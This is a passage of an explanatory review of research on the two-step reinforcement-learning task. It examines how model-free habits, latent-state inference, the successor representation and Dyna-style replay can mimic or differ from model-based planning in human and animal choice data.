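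Other researchers had noticed parts of the problem. In 2013, Peter Smittenaar's group and, separately, Amir Dezfouli and Bernard Balleine pointed out that model-free learners could produce the interaction if reward probabilities changed slowly. In 2016, Miller, Brody and Botvinick presented simulations suggesting that the common analyses could mislead, and proposed one that assumes less about the strategies (*Identifying Model-Based and Model-Free Patterns in Behavior on Multi-Step Tasks*).

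### Correcting for the starting values

The second table suggests that we can fix this by comparing correct choices only with correct choices and incorrect choices only with incorrect ones. A regression can do this with one more predictor, coded +0.5 if the previous choice was correct and −0.5 if it was not. Smittenaar's group had proposed this predictor, and Akam and colleagues tested it. The learner doesn't know which choice is correct, but the experimenter does because they set the reward probabilities.

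With the new predictor in the regression, the model-free learner's interaction was no longer significant (P = 0.67). Because the simulation had 100,000 trials, any remaining effect must be small. The planner's interaction remained significant (P < 10⁻¹²), but its coefficient fell by 32.3%. Some of the planner's original interaction had come from its starting values, since a planner also prefers the correct action before the trial begins. Uncorrected coefficients can therefore exaggerate planning even in a real planner.

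The correction also works for model-free learners with λ below 1. The corrected interaction is negative at λ = 0, and it was not positive at any value of λ that Akam and colleagues tried. A positive corrected interaction therefore rules out this family of learners, but not the extended-state strategies, which respond to both where the last trial ended and its outcome.

Adding the extra predictor makes the estimates less precise in real experiments. Correct choices and the interaction are correlated (about 0.54 in the example with 75% correct choices), so the regression has less independent information about the effect of each. Akam and colleagues warn that reliable results may need larger datasets.

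A simple correct-or-incorrect code is also inadequate when reward probabilities drift. It counts a choice as correct whether the reward probabilities are 0.51 for the state the choice usually leads to and 0.49 for the other, or 0.9 and 0.1, but the learner will have a much stronger preference in the second case. In a reduced task with drifting probabilities, this code left some of the false interaction (P < 10⁻³). When Akam and colleagues replaced it with the reward probability of the state that the chosen action usually leads to minus that of the other state, the false interaction disappeared (P = 0.78).

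### How small changes alter the predictions

The reduced task changed several things at once. Feher da Silva and Hare isolated the important one, the reward probabilities, by keeping the original 70/30 transitions and the choice at the second stage. They simulated 1,000 model-free learners and 1,000 planners for 250 trials under each set of reward probabilities.

The model-free learners showed the interaction when the options in one state always gave a reward with probability 0.8 and those in the other with probability 0.2, but not when every option had a probability of 0.5. The lasting difference between the states therefore causes the interaction, which requires neither fixed probabilities nor the absence of a second-stage choice. The task of Miller and colleagues supports this. Its probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 had a 2% chance of swapping on each trial, except shortly after a swap. When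 Feher da Silva and Hare raised that chance to 20%, the usual model-free pattern returned.

Two predictors correct the false interaction, one for the first-stage action the learner chose and one for the state it reached. The second is necessary only when λ is below 1, because then the value of the state reached affects the value of the action. This correction suits a task in which the same action is correct throughout. If the good state changes every 50 trials, each action is correct about half the time, so a predictor for the action can't replace one for whether the choice was correct.

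Their other example affects planners. In the standard prediction, a planner's stay probabilities depend only on the interaction, with no separate effect of transition. This holds only if the values of the two states add up to 1. Suppose the planner has just chosen A. A reward in *a*, after a common transition, raises V(a) by α·[1 − V(a)]. No reward in *b*, after a rare transition, lowers V(b) by α·V(b). Both events favour A, but they favour it equally only if

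1 − V(a) = V(b), or V(a) + V(b) = 1

If both states are worth 0.8 and α is 0.5, a reward in state A raises A's value advantage by 0.1, while a missing reward in the other state raises it by 0.4. When most trials are rewarded, a missing reward is more surprising than a reward, so the planner learns more from it. With β = 5 and one value per state, the planner stays after a reward with probability 0.55 if the transition was common and 0.45 if it was rare. After no reward, the probabilities are 0.31 and 0.69. Averaged equally over the two outcomes, the planner is more likely to stay after rare transitions than after common ones.

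Feher da Silva and Hare derived the size of this effect:

transition coefficient = [1 − V(a) − V(b)] × interaction coefficient

In the example, the interaction coefficient is 0.5 and the transition coefficient is −0.6 × 0.5 = −0.3. The extra predictors for the chosen action and the state reached do not remove this transition effect. There is no need to remove it, because it comes from planning, and the model-free learners in the same task showed only an effect of reward. But a researcher who expected planners to show no transition effect could easily mistake it for something other than planning.

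The redesigned task of Kool and colleagues has a version of the starting-value problem. After a reward on the red planet, even their simulated model-free learner was more likely to return there from the other pair of spaceships. This happens because a good reward usually means that the planet has been giving good rewards for several trials, so the learner has had time to learn this separately for each pair.

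Kool and colleagues therefore relied on the fitted hybrid model, which carries the learner's values forward from trial to trial and so takes the starting values into account. They simulated 200 learners with known parameters and fitted the model to their choices. The true and estimated values of the weight w correlated at 0.68, so less than half of the variation in the estimates reflected variation in the true weights. Conditions were favourable, because the fitted model was the same one that had generated the choices. Feher da Silva and Hare recommend running such simulations for every new version of the task before collecting any data.

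### The original task

The starting values matter much less in the original task. Suppose the better state gives a reward with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.5, and the learner chooses correctly 55% of the time. Its choice is then correct on about 60% of trials with either a common transition and a reward or a rare transition and no reward, and on about 50% of the other trials. In the reduced task, these figures were 92% and 43%. The learner's preference for the correct action is also weaker to begin with, because the actions differ so little in value.

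Akam and colleagues found a false interaction when they simulated the λ = 1 learner on the original task, but it was so small that it reached only P = 0.01 in simulations totalling 100,000 trials, about as many as 500 human sessions. Daw and colleagues found a far more significant interaction in 17 sessions, and Kool and colleagues found it again in the 197 people who played the original design (p < 0.001). Starting values therefore can't account for the early human results.

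## Habits that respond to a richer state

The model-free learners described so far store one value for A and one for B, as if every first-stage choice arose in the same situation. The experimenter defines the task this way, but a participant may distinguish choices by what happened just before them, such as a reward in *a* or a failure in *b*. A learner that does this can form a separate habit for each preceding event. Akam and colleagues simulated two of these extended-state strategies, and both produce the planning signature even when the regression includes the correct-choice predictor.

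### A fixed rule for each ending

The reward-as-cue strategy uses the end of one trial as a signal for the next choice, much as a trained rat might press one lever after a high tone and another after a low one. It has four rules:

- After a reward in *a*, choose A.
- After a reward in *b*, choose B.
- After no reward in *a*, choose B.
- After no reward in *b*, choose A.

The rules mention neither the previous choice nor the transition. To see why they still produce the planning signature, suppose the previous choice was A. If a common transition led to *a* and the trial paid, the learner picks A again. If a rare transition led to *b* and the trial paid, it picks B. When the trial did not pay, it picks B after the common transition and A after the rare one. The same holds with the letters exchanged if the previous choice was B. A learner that follows the rules without error therefore always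 stays after a rewarded common transition or an unrewarded rare one, and always switches otherwise:

Planning index = (1 + 1) − (0 + 0) = 2
Reward index = (1 + 0) − (0 + 1) = 0

A perfectly consistent planner gets exactly the same scores.

The simulated learner does not start with these rules. It keeps eight values, one for each action after each of the four endings, and updates them as an ordinary model-free learner would:

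Q(ending, action) ← Q(ending, action) + α·[r − Q(ending, action)]

Here *ending* is how the previous trial finished, and *r* is the outcome of the current one. In the reduced task, these are enough for the learner to discover the rules. Suppose the learner reaches the good state on 60% of trials. Rewards in *a* then come mostly from blocks in which *a* is the good state, in the ratio 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 to 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, so *a* is good after 86% of them. A correct choice is rewarded with probability 0.68 and an incorrect one with probability 0.32. After a reward in *a*, the value of action A is therefore about 0.63 and that of B about 0.37. After a failure in *a*, *a* is good only 27% of the time, and the values are about 0.42 for A and 0.58 for B. The preference is weaker after a failure, but it still favors the action more likely to be correct.

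These values are averages over both kinds of block, so they can stay the same when the reward probabilities swap. After every swap, a plain model-free learner has to unlearn its preference for one action and learn to prefer the other. The reward-as-cue learner adapts without learning anything new, because rewards start arriving in a different place and trigger a different rule.

Its earnings are easy to work out for the error-free version. Take a block in which *a* is the good state. If the last trial ended in *a*, it paid with probability 0.8, and the rule then picks A, the correct action. If it ended in *b*, it failed to pay with probability 0.8, and the rule again picks A. So the learner chooses correctly on 80% of trials, wherever it has just been, and wins with probability

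0.8 × 0.68 + 0.2 × 0.32 = 0.608

The rule does worse only on the first trial after each swap, when it still reflects the old block and the choice is correct just 20% of the time. With a swap every 50 trials, this lowers the average win rate to about 60.4%. That puts the reward-as-cue learner between the best λ = 1 learner, which won on 59.4% of trials, and the planner, which won on 64.9%. It also beat the plain model-free learners with λ = 1 and λ = 0 in Akam and colleagues' simulations. The changes that make planning worthwhile in the reduced task also give an animal a reason to acquire this habit.

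### Looking back more than one trial

The strategy earns less reward than the planner because it ignores everything before the last trial. Suppose ten visits to *b* are all rewarded and the eleventh is not. For a planner with a learning rate of 0.5, the value of *b* drops from almost 1 to about 0.5. If *a* is worth 0.2, the planner still favours B, while the reward-as-cue learner switches to A.

A lagged regression can detect this difference. The usual analysis estimates how the last trial affects the next choice. The lagged version also includes earlier trials, with four predictors at each lag, one for each combination of transition and outcome. For example, the coefficient for a rare, rewarded trial at a lag of two measures how much such a trial makes the learner repeat that choice two trials later. Kevin Miller's group presented this analysis at a conference in 2013.

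In the simulations, the λ = 1 learner tended to repeat rewarded choices after both transitions, and this effect faded smoothly over later trials. The planner's coefficients also faded smoothly, but with the signs of the planning signature. The reward-as-cue learner had coefficients with those same signs for the last trial, and beyond that nothing predicted its choices. (The λ = 0 learner showed a complicated pattern that did not fade smoothly, so an irregular curve is no sign of planning either.)

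Researchers studying real participants should check whether the interaction persists at longer lags. Someone who combined the four rules with an ordinary habit would still show effects of older rewards, but these effects would come from the habit and would not depend on the transition.

### Inferring which state is good

A learner can keep the fixed responses and still use more of the past. The latent-state strategy assumes that one second-stage state is good and the other bad at any time, and that they occasionally swap. Which one is good is the latent, or hidden, state of the task. The learner keeps a single number *p*, its belief that *b* is the good state, and revises it with Bayes' rule. After a reward in *b*, the new belief is

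p′ = 0.8·p / [0.8·p + 0.2·(1 − p)]

and after a failure in *b* the 0.8 and the 0.2 change places. A failure in *a* counts exactly as much in favour of *b* as a reward in *b* does. In terms of odds, the rule is simple: every trial multiplies the odds on *b* by four or divides them by four.

The learner then allows for a swap before the next trial. If it assumes that swaps happen with probability ω, the corrected belief is

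p″ = (1 − ω)·p′ + ω·(1 − p′)

For blocks of 50 trials, ω is 0.02. The learner then takes the action attached to the more probable state, which is B if *p* is above 0.5 and A if it is below. It makes the opposite choice with a small probability ε. Akam and colleagues assumed that the learner had already attached B to *b*, and did not simulate how it would come to do so.

In the rare transition from the earlier examples, the learner starts with even beliefs, chooses A, lands in *b* and wins. Its belief in *b* rises to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8, and the correction for swaps lowers this to 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.788. It therefore switches to B, as a planner with equal starting values would tend to do. The calculation doesn't use the transition, so if the learner had reached *b* by choosing B, its belief would have risen by the same amount, and choosing B again would have counted as staying.

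Unlike the reward-as-cue strategy, the latent-state learner looks like planning in the lagged regression. It accumulates evidence over several trials, so its coefficients shrink gradually at longer lags and have the same signs as the planner's. With the best settings for each, it also wins about as often as the planner in the reduced task, and Akam and colleagues found no significant difference between the two.

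### Where the latent-state learner and the planner part

The latent-state learner and the planner can still differ after an unusual run of outcomes. Suppose the latent-state learner has a belief of 0.95 that *b* is good, and the planner values *b* at 0.9 and *a* at 0.1. Both then visit *b* three times in a row without reward. The planner has a learning rate of 0.5 and β = 5, and the latent-state learner has ω = 0.02 and ε = 0.19.

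| Failures in *b* so far | Belief that *b* is good | Latent-state learner chooses B | Planner's value of *b* | Planner chooses B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.225 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.1125 | 0.51 |

After the third failure, the latent-state learner clearly favours A, while the planner is almost indifferent, because its values are now 0.1125 and 0.1. More failures would barely help the planner, because the value of *b* cannot fall below 0, and even at 0 the planner would choose A only 57% of the time.

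This is because the planner learns about each state separately. A failure in *b* lowers the value of *b* but doesn't change the value of *a*, so the planner has to visit *a* to discover that it has become good. The latent-state learner assumes that exactly one state is good, so a failure in *b* also makes it more confident that *a* is good.

This difference concerns how the two learn about rewards, and it has nothing to do with planning. A planner could just as well use the belief *p*. It would value *b* at 0.8·p + 0.2·(1 − p) and *a* at 0.2·p + 0.8·(1 − p), then weigh these values by the transition probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The result is

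Q(B) − Q(A) = 0.6 × 0.6·(2p − 1) = 0.36·(2p − 1)

which is positive whenever *p* is above 0.5. This inferring planner would favour the same action as the latent-state learner on every trial. If the two also turned their preferences into choices in the same way, no amount of data from a task with fixed transitions could tell them apart.

### Fitting each learner to the others' choices

Akam and colleagues tested how well model fitting separates the strategies they had simulated. The five learners were plain model-free learners with λ = 0 and λ = 1, the planner that learns about each state separately, and the two extended-state learners. To make their behaviour comparable, they set the planner's learning rate to 0.5 and its β to 5, then gave the others the settings that best reproduced the planner's choices. Each learner played ten sessions of 10,000 trials. They then fitted all five models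 to each learner's choices. Each model has two parameters in the reduced task, so the likelihoods are directly comparable.

Each learner's own model fitted its choices best. This was also true of the planner and the latent-state learner in the original task. So with enough data, the comparison can identify the right model among these five. But the planner's model also fitted the latent-state learner's choices better than either plain model-free model did. A researcher who compared only those three models would conclude that the latent-state learner plans. The comparison in the 2011 experiment had the same limitation.

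The reward-as-cue model fit the reward-as-cue learner's choices better than the latent-state model did, but only at P = 0.027, whereas every other difference reached P < 10⁻⁴. This is probably because the latent-state model can imitate the four rules. If the assumed probability of a swap is above about 0.16, the correction for possible swaps always pulls the belief back below 0.8. One contrary outcome divides the odds by four, which is enough to reverse any belief below 0.8, so the last trial alone decides the next choice. The two strategies are therefore similar, and differ in how quickly the learner discounts old evidence.

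Akam and colleagues recommend model comparison as probably the best way to distinguish latent-state inference from planning, but they list several obstacles. The differences in fit were small, particularly in the original task, and they reached significance with 100,000 trials per learner, whereas experimental datasets are usually much smaller. Real subjects may also mix strategies, and none of the candidate models is likely to match them exactly. The inferring planner adds a more basic problem, because finding that the latent-state model fits an animal's choices best would be good evidence that the animal treats the two states as linked, but would not show whether it then looks up a response or works out where each action leads.

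### Is it model-free?

Akam and colleagues describe both extended-state strategies as model-free in the abstract of *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* That description fits the reward-as-cue learner, which uses the ordinary model-free update and differs from the λ = 1 learner only in having four situations instead of one.

The latent-state learner is harder to classify. It represents how often a good state and a bad state give reward, and that the two swap, and it combines this information using Bayes' rule. It would be odd to say that it has no model at all. Akam and colleagues accept this in their discussion, where they call the hidden state "a form of world model" and say that the strategy goes beyond classical model-free learning. They still distinguish it from model-based learning, which they define as using a model that predicts the next state from the chosen action. The latent-state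 learner has no such model, only a belief about where rewards are, which triggers a stored response.

The distinction matters in practice. Suppose a reliable source tells each learner, between two trials, that A now usually leads to *b* and B to *a*.

| Learner | What it stores | Response to the news |
|---|---|---|
| Plain model-free | A value for each action | None, until rewards change the values |
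| Reward-as-cue | A value for each action after each ending | None, until rewards change the values |
| Latent-state | A belief about which state is good, and a response for each belief | None, because the responses are fixed |
| Planner | A value for each state, and the transition probabilities | Reverses its preference at once |

By this test, the latent-state learner behaves habitually. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection*, a later study using a two-step task whose transitions sometimes reverse, accordingly calls such mappings "habit-like strategies".

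Other algorithms combine models and habits in the opposite way. In Dyna, which Daw and colleagues mention, a model-free learner trains offline on experience simulated by a world model. The learner only looks up stored values when it chooses, but those values depend on predictions of where actions lead. The latent-state learner uses its knowledge of the world when it chooses, but that knowledge includes no such predictions. A single label cannot describe both, which gives some support to the view, which Akam and colleagues also mention, that model-free and model-based are better seen as the ends of a spectrum. The narrower definition is still more useful for the two-step task, because researchers use the planning signature as evidence that a subject predicts the results of its actions, and neither extended-state strategy makes such predictions.

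Akam and colleagues compare the latent-state strategy to an ordinary commute. Someone who has driven to work for years may no longer compare routes in detail. They only consider whether it is rush hour, then take the route they associate with the answer. Judging whether it is rush hour requires some understanding of traffic, but the choice of route has become automatic.

### What people learn without instructions

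People can infer a hidden state. In reversal-learning experiments, where one of two options is better and the better option occasionally changes, humans and monkeys learn that the task has two conditions and infer which one currently holds. Akam and colleagues still doubt that extended-state strategies explain most of the human results on the original two-step task. Participants usually play only about 200 trials, and a learner has to experience several changes in the reward probabilities before it can notice that the place of the last reward predicts the best next action. Experimenters also explain the task's structure to participants beforehand.

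The reward-as-cue learner has eight first-stage values, so a session of 200 trials gives it about 25 updates for each. In simulations of the reduced task, the learning rate that best reproduced the planner's choices was 0.0034, at which a value needs about 200 updates to move halfway to its target. A higher rate would speed up learning but make the values noisier. The regularity is also much weaker in the original task, because a reward in *a* gives little information about whether A is the better action. In 100,000 simulated trials of that task, the learned version of the strategy produced an interaction that reached only P = 0.01.

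The latent-state learner is harder to dismiss on these grounds. For the original task, Akam and colleagues set its assumed reward probabilities to 0.625 and 0.375, so each outcome changed the odds by a factor of only 1.67, yet its choices still closely resembled the planner's. It remains doubtful whether anyone could learn such a strategy from so little experience.

However, this argument has a gap because it assumes that people learn the rules by trial and error. Someone who has just heard how the transitions work could reason once that, after a reward on the red planet, they should choose the rocket that usually goes there, and then apply this rule for the rest of the session. Although instructions make planning more likely, they also make it easy to find a rule that replaces it.

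Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and colleagues (2022), in *Explicit knowledge of task structure is a primary determinant of human model-based action*, studied what people learn without any explanation of the task. Their task closely resembled the reduced task but added neutral blocks, in which both states gave a reward with probability 0.4. The 67 healthy volunteers who played the version with fixed transitions saw four circles on a screen and had to work out even which keys selected them. They played four sessions of 300 trials in one day.

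In the first session, rewards strongly affected the next choice (a coefficient of 1.17), but the interaction between reward and transition was small and not significant (0.1, P = 0.1). By the third session the interaction had grown by 0.39 (P < 0.001). This growth came from a minority of participants. When the researchers fitted each person separately, adding a planner to the model-free learner significantly improved the fit for only ten of the 67, and about three would have passed the 0.05 threshold by chance. After the third session, the experimenters explained the task to some of the healthy volunteers and to all the patients in two groups, one with obsessive-compulsive disorder and one with mood and anxiety disorders. The planning signature then rose strongly, by a similar amount in all three groups.

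These results are evidence against people learning the four rules by trial and error, at least over several hundred trials. The regularity was strong in this task, and a learner that used it would have earned more, yet few people picked it up. It is less clear what the ten were doing. People became more likely to repeat a choice after common transitions, as a planner does if it keeps revising its estimates of the transitions, and Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues see this as further evidence of planning. But the reward-as-cue learner can show this effect too. Its preferences are stronger after rewards than after failures, so it repeats its choice slightly more often after common transitions than after rare ones.

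Even in the first session, the volunteers pressed the second-stage key faster after a common transition (399 milliseconds) than after a rare one (514 milliseconds). They were already expecting the usual state, although their first choices showed no sign of it. *Mouse tracking reveals structure knowledge in the absence of model-based choice* (2020) reports the same dissociation. People's mouse movements showed that they often knew which second-stage state was coming, but they did not use this knowledge in their first choice. So showing that someone has learned the transitions does not establish that they use them to plan.

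Knowing that the first choice matters is not enough either. In one experiment in *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values* (2022), 21 people were told that the coloured shape they chose would affect which shapes came next, but not that the effect depended on colour. Their choices showed a clear effect of reward but no significant interaction between reward and transition (p = 0.74).

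### Training and a second task

If planning takes mental effort and a stored rule does not, a distracting task should disrupt only planning. Otto, Gershman and colleagues (2013) found in *The Curse of Planning* that people relied more on model-free learning while doing a demanding second task. This suggests that the planning signature in untrained people does not come from a well-practised habit. This evidence is not conclusive, because even the reward-as-cue strategy requires remembering how the last trial ended, and a second task could interfere with that memory.

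Economides, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2015), in *Model-Based Reasoning in Humans Becomes Automatic with Training*, tested whether practice changes this. Their second task began with two digits that flashed above the first-stage options for a fifth of a second. The digits differed in value and printed size, and the higher number was usually printed smaller. After the trial's outcome, participants had to report which side had shown the higher number or the larger print, depending on a word on the screen, so they had to remember both while they played. One group of 22 people did blocks with and without the second task on three consecutive days. Another group of 23 played the two-step task alone for two days, 256 trials a day, and did the second task only on the third day.

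On the first day, the second task lowered the first group's fitted weight w by 0.12 (p = 0.01). On the third day, it made no significant difference in the group that had practised the two-step task alone. A significant drop in one group and a non-significant one in another is weak evidence that the groups differ, but the first group's progress is also consistent with a difference. Its w under distraction rose by 0.32 between the first day and the third (p < 0.001), compared with 0.11 without distraction. Part of that rise may reflect practice at the second task, since accuracy on it rose from 82% to 90%. The researchers also excluded 13 of the 35 people recruited for the first group, 11 of them for poor performance on the second task, so the results describe people who could manage both tasks.

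Economides and colleagues concluded that planning can become automatic. Akam and colleagues proposed instead that training had replaced planning with an extended-state strategy. The fitted weight cannot settle this, because the hybrid model counts any interaction as planning. In the lagged regression, the planning signature under distraction extended three trials back for the group given the second task only on the third day. The reward-as-cue strategy depends only on the last trial, so it can't fully explain this result. Latent-state inference remains possible, although it would have had to develop in a task where reward probabilities drift slowly and the regularity it exploits is weak.

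Economides and colleagues acknowledge that the trained choices "may not be truly model-based". Participants might, for instance, plan at the end of a trial, before the distraction returns, and store the result. They might also use a shortcut, crediting the outcome after a rare transition to the action they did not choose. This shortcut credits every outcome in *a* to A and every outcome in *b* to B, whichever action was chosen, so the value of A equals the value of *a*. In a version with one option per state, the two action values differ by V(a) − V(b), while the planner's differ by 0.4 times as much under 70/30 transitions. A person using the shortcut with β = 2 would therefore choose each action with the same probability as a planner with β = 5.

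*No substantial change in the balance between model-free and model-based control* (Grosskurth, Bach and colleagues, 2019) reports a longer training study that found less change. Twenty people played the original task once a week for five weeks, 1,005 trials in all, without a second task. The fitted model had separate strengths for planning and model-free learning instead of a single weight, and neither strength changed significantly over the five sessions (p = 0.76 for planning and 0.33 for model-free learning). The simple regression did show changes, including a smaller effect of reward after the first session. But only the learning rates changed in the fitted model, and simulations showed that learning rates also affect the regression coefficients.

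The two studies do not contradict each other, because Economides and colleagues found only a modest change without distraction. With 20 participants, Grosskurth and colleagues could also have missed a substantial change. They calculated that, even assuming very stable individual differences, they had an 80% chance of detecting a change in planning strength only if it was at least 55%.

They measured that stability, which was not possible in the 2011 experiment. The reliability of planning strength was 0.83 for the average of all five sessions. The standard conversion formula gives about 0.49 for a single session, which is as much data as most studies have.

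Stable fitted strengths do not show that people kept using the same strategy. Grosskurth and colleagues' model fitted equally well in every session, which they take as a sign that no new strategy outside the model had appeared. In simulations by Akam and colleagues, however, a model of planning gave a good fit to choices made by latent-state inference. Participants could therefore have moved from planning to latent-state inference over the five weeks with little change in the fitted planning strength or the quality of the fit.

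## Stored predictions and other strategies between habit and planning

A learner can predict where its actions lead without working through the steps at the moment of choice. It can store the predictions in advance, or plan after an outcome and save the result. In the two-step task, such a learner makes much the same choices as a planner, so researchers have had to use other experiments to distinguish them.

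### The successor representation

The successor representation, which Peter Dayan proposed in 1993, is a table of the states that tend to follow each state. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, define each entry as the number of visits to state s′ that the learner expects after starting in s:

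M(s, s′) = E[Σ γᵗ·I(sₜ = s′) | s₀ = s]

I is 1 if the learner is in s′ at step t and 0 otherwise. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later visits count for less. To value a state, the learner multiplies the expected visits by the reward R(s′) it currently expects in each place, and adds up the results:

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′)·R(s′)

The learner keeps its reward estimates outside the table, so a new reward immediately changes the value of every state that leads to it. The table itself grows out of experience. After each move from s to s′, the learner adjusts the whole row for s:

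M(s, ·) ← M(s, ·) + α·[1ₛ + γ·M(s′, ·) − M(s, ·)]

Here 1ₛ is a row with a 1 for s and zeros elsewhere. The rule is the model-free update with visits in place of rewards. Russek and colleagues hesitate to call it model-free, though, because the table is a sort of long-run model of the transitions. Researchers have mostly assumed that people learn the table with this rule. In *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior*, Kahn, Bassett and Daw (2025) use reaction times to compare it with alternatives that have eligibility traces, which update several earlier states at once.

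### Why the reduced task cannot separate it from planning

In the reduced task, the table needs one row for each first-stage action. Whenever A leads to *a*, the entry for *a* moves towards 1 and the entry for *b* towards 0, and a rare transition moves them the other way. With enough experience, and a learning rate that shrinks as it accumulates, the entries settle at 0.8 and 0.2. With γ = 1, the action values are

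Q(A) = 0.8·V(a) + 0.2·V(b)
Q(B) = 0.2·V(a) + 0.8·V(b)

These values are exactly the planner's. Suppose both states are worth 0.5, and a reward after a rare transition from A to *b* raises V(b) to 0.75. Both learners then value A at 0.55 and B at 0.70, and with β = 5 both repeat A with probability 0.32. Stay probabilities, lagged regressions and model comparisons therefore cannot distinguish them.

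The match is exact because only one transition lies between the choice and the reward. The long-run prediction is therefore the same as the prediction of the next step, and both learners use it to weight the rewards in the same sum. Some animal versions of the task reverse the transitions, but this would not distinguish the table from a planner that updates its transition estimates at the same rate, because every experience of the new transitions begins with a first-stage choice.

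### What a second-stage choice changes

The original task is more complicated because the participant chooses again in the second-stage state. A planner values *a* by the better of its two options. The successor table records the learner's past choices there, so the learner values *a* by an average of the two options, weighted by how often it has chosen each.

Suppose the options in *a* are worth 0.6 and 0.4, and the learner has taken the better one on 90% of its visits. The planner values *a* at 0.6 and the successor learner at 0.58. The learner then tries the other option and wins nothing, which lowers that option's value to 0.2. The planner's value of *a* stays at 0.6, but the successor learner's falls to 0.56, or to 0.52 if its table also moves a tenth of the way towards the unusual choice. These differences are small, and the 70/30 transitions still affect the successor learner's values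 as before, so it shows the planning signature here too. *A general model of hippocampal and dorsal striatal learning and decision making* (Geerts, Chersi and colleagues, 2020) combines a successor learner with a model-free one, giving more weight to whichever has recently predicted better. It reports that this combination, which contains no step-by-step planner, explains choices in multistep decision tasks.

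Kahn and Daw (2025), in *Humans rationally balance detailed and temporally abstract world models*, used the successor learner's dependence on past choices to distinguish it from a planner. In their experiment, 100 people repeatedly chose one of two islands and then one of the two boats there. Between these rounds, a randomly selected boat came to the participant and revealed whether it had treasure. A planner responds to this result only if it bears on the best boat at an island, whereas a successor learner responds according to how often it has chosen the revealed boat.

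The boats on one island began with reward probabilities of 0.15 and 0.85, and those on the other with 0.325 and 0.675. At some points the experimenters swapped the two probabilities within each island. The best boat was still on the first island, but anyone who valued each island by the boat they used to choose there would now rate the first at 0.15 and the second at 0.325, and sail to the wrong one. After other swaps, valuing the islands this way still led to the better one. Kahn and Daw found that people mixed the two strategies to different degrees, and relied less on stored predictions when future states were less predictable.

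### Changed rewards and changed transitions

Longer sequences separate the strategies more clearly, because a link in the middle can change without the learner travelling to it from the start. Russek and colleagues showed this in simulated mazes. When a reward appeared in a new place, a successor learner that had explored the maze immediately took the shortest path to it. When a barrier blocked its usual path, the learner learned about the barrier only at the square next to it. From the start, it still headed for the barrier, because its predictions for the earlier squares had not changed.

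The human version of this comparison uses reward revaluation and transition revaluation. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* explains that researchers had traditionally taken success at either as a sign of model-based learning, because both involve a change at a distance from the choice.

Several of the researchers behind the maze simulations ran two such experiments. In the first, 58 volunteers watched two sequences of three images, each ending in a reward. Suppose image 1 leads to image 3 and then to image 5, worth 10 points, while image 2 leads to image 4 and then to image 6, worth 1 point. The volunteers learned both sequences and rated which starting image they preferred. They then saw only the last two images of each sequence, with one change:

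- In the reward condition, the experimenters swapped the rewards, so that image 5 was worth 1 point and image 6 was worth 10.
- In the transition condition, they swapped the links, so that image 3 led to image 6 and image 4 to image 5.

Either way, image 2 was now the better start. The volunteers rated the starting images again without having seen them since the change. A model-free learner would still prefer image 1 in both conditions, and a planner would switch to image 2 in both. A successor learner would switch only in the reward condition. Its row for image 1 still predicts image 5, so the value it computes for image 1 reflects the new reward at image 5 but not the new link from image 3.

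Each volunteer played eight games of each kind and four in which nothing changed. Preferences shifted more after reward changes than after transition changes (p < 0.01), but they still shifted far more after transition changes than after no change (p < 0.001). The volunteers also answered more slowly after transition changes than after reward changes (p < 0.05), which would fit the idea that they sometimes resorted to slower, step-by-step planning.

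People may just learn new links less well than new rewards. The second experiment, with 88 people online, addressed this possibility with a third kind of change, called policy revaluation. Participants moved through a castle, choosing first between two middle rooms and then between doors to treasure rooms. In the policy condition, the largest treasure appeared in a room that participants could already reach but had had no reason to enter. Only a reward had changed, but a successor table would still mislead them because it recorded that they usually left the middle room by a different door.

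Compared with a control game, the odds of switching to the newly better first choice were about 22 times higher after a reward change, 12 times higher after a policy change and 10 times higher after a transition change. The reward condition differed from the other two (p < 0.005), which did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.58). Difficulty learning new links can't explain the trouble people had with the policy change.

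Russek and colleagues simulated another candidate, a planner that rebuilds its table from single transitions whenever it chooses but uses its past behaviour to predict its actions at later steps. It found a way around the barrier but missed a larger reward off its usual route. People had about as much difficulty with changed transitions as with changed policies, so this planner alone does not explain the pattern either.

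The results are good evidence for a mixture. A pure successor learner would have ignored the transition and policy changes entirely, and a pure planner would have handled all three changes alike. The good fit of a formal mixture model adds little, because the researchers fitted its two free parameters to only three average scores in the first experiment and four in the second. Averages also can't show whether each person used both strategies or different people used different ones. And people could have handled the changed transitions by updating their stored predictions beforehand, rather than by planning at the moment of choice.

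### Planning after the outcome

Dyna plans between choices by training stored values on simulated experience. In the reduced task, this could produce the planning signature. After the rare transition to *b* in the earlier example, the planner values B at 0.70. If a Dyna learner has stored a value of 0.5 for B, it can simulate choosing B repeatedly in the pause before the next trial, each time moving the stored value a tenth of the way towards the value of the state it reaches. On average, five simulations cover 41% of the distance to 0.70, and 20 cover 88%. The strength of the signature would then depend on the length of the pause.

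Russek and colleagues applied the same method to the successor table. Their learner replays remembered transitions at rest and updates the table as if it would now take the best action at each step. With 10,000 replays, it adapted to a new reward, a barrier and a larger reward off its usual route. With too few replays, ordinary Dyna failed all three tests, but this learner could still adapt to the new reward. If people update a successor table at rest, interrupting their rest should impair their response to changed transitions but leave their response to changed rewards largely intact.

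People can also use a model at feedback to work out what has just happened. Moran, Keramati and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Retrospective model-based inference guides model-free credit assignment*. Their 40 participants did a task set in a castle, where each of four objects opened two of four rooms. On most trials, participants chose an object and collected any treasure in its rooms. On every third trial, they chose a pair of objects, and a "ghost" secretly picked one of the two. Suppose the pair was a key, which opens the green and brown rooms, and a stove, which opens the green and blue rooms. The green room opened first whichever object the ghost had picked. If the brown room opened next, the ghost must have picked the key.

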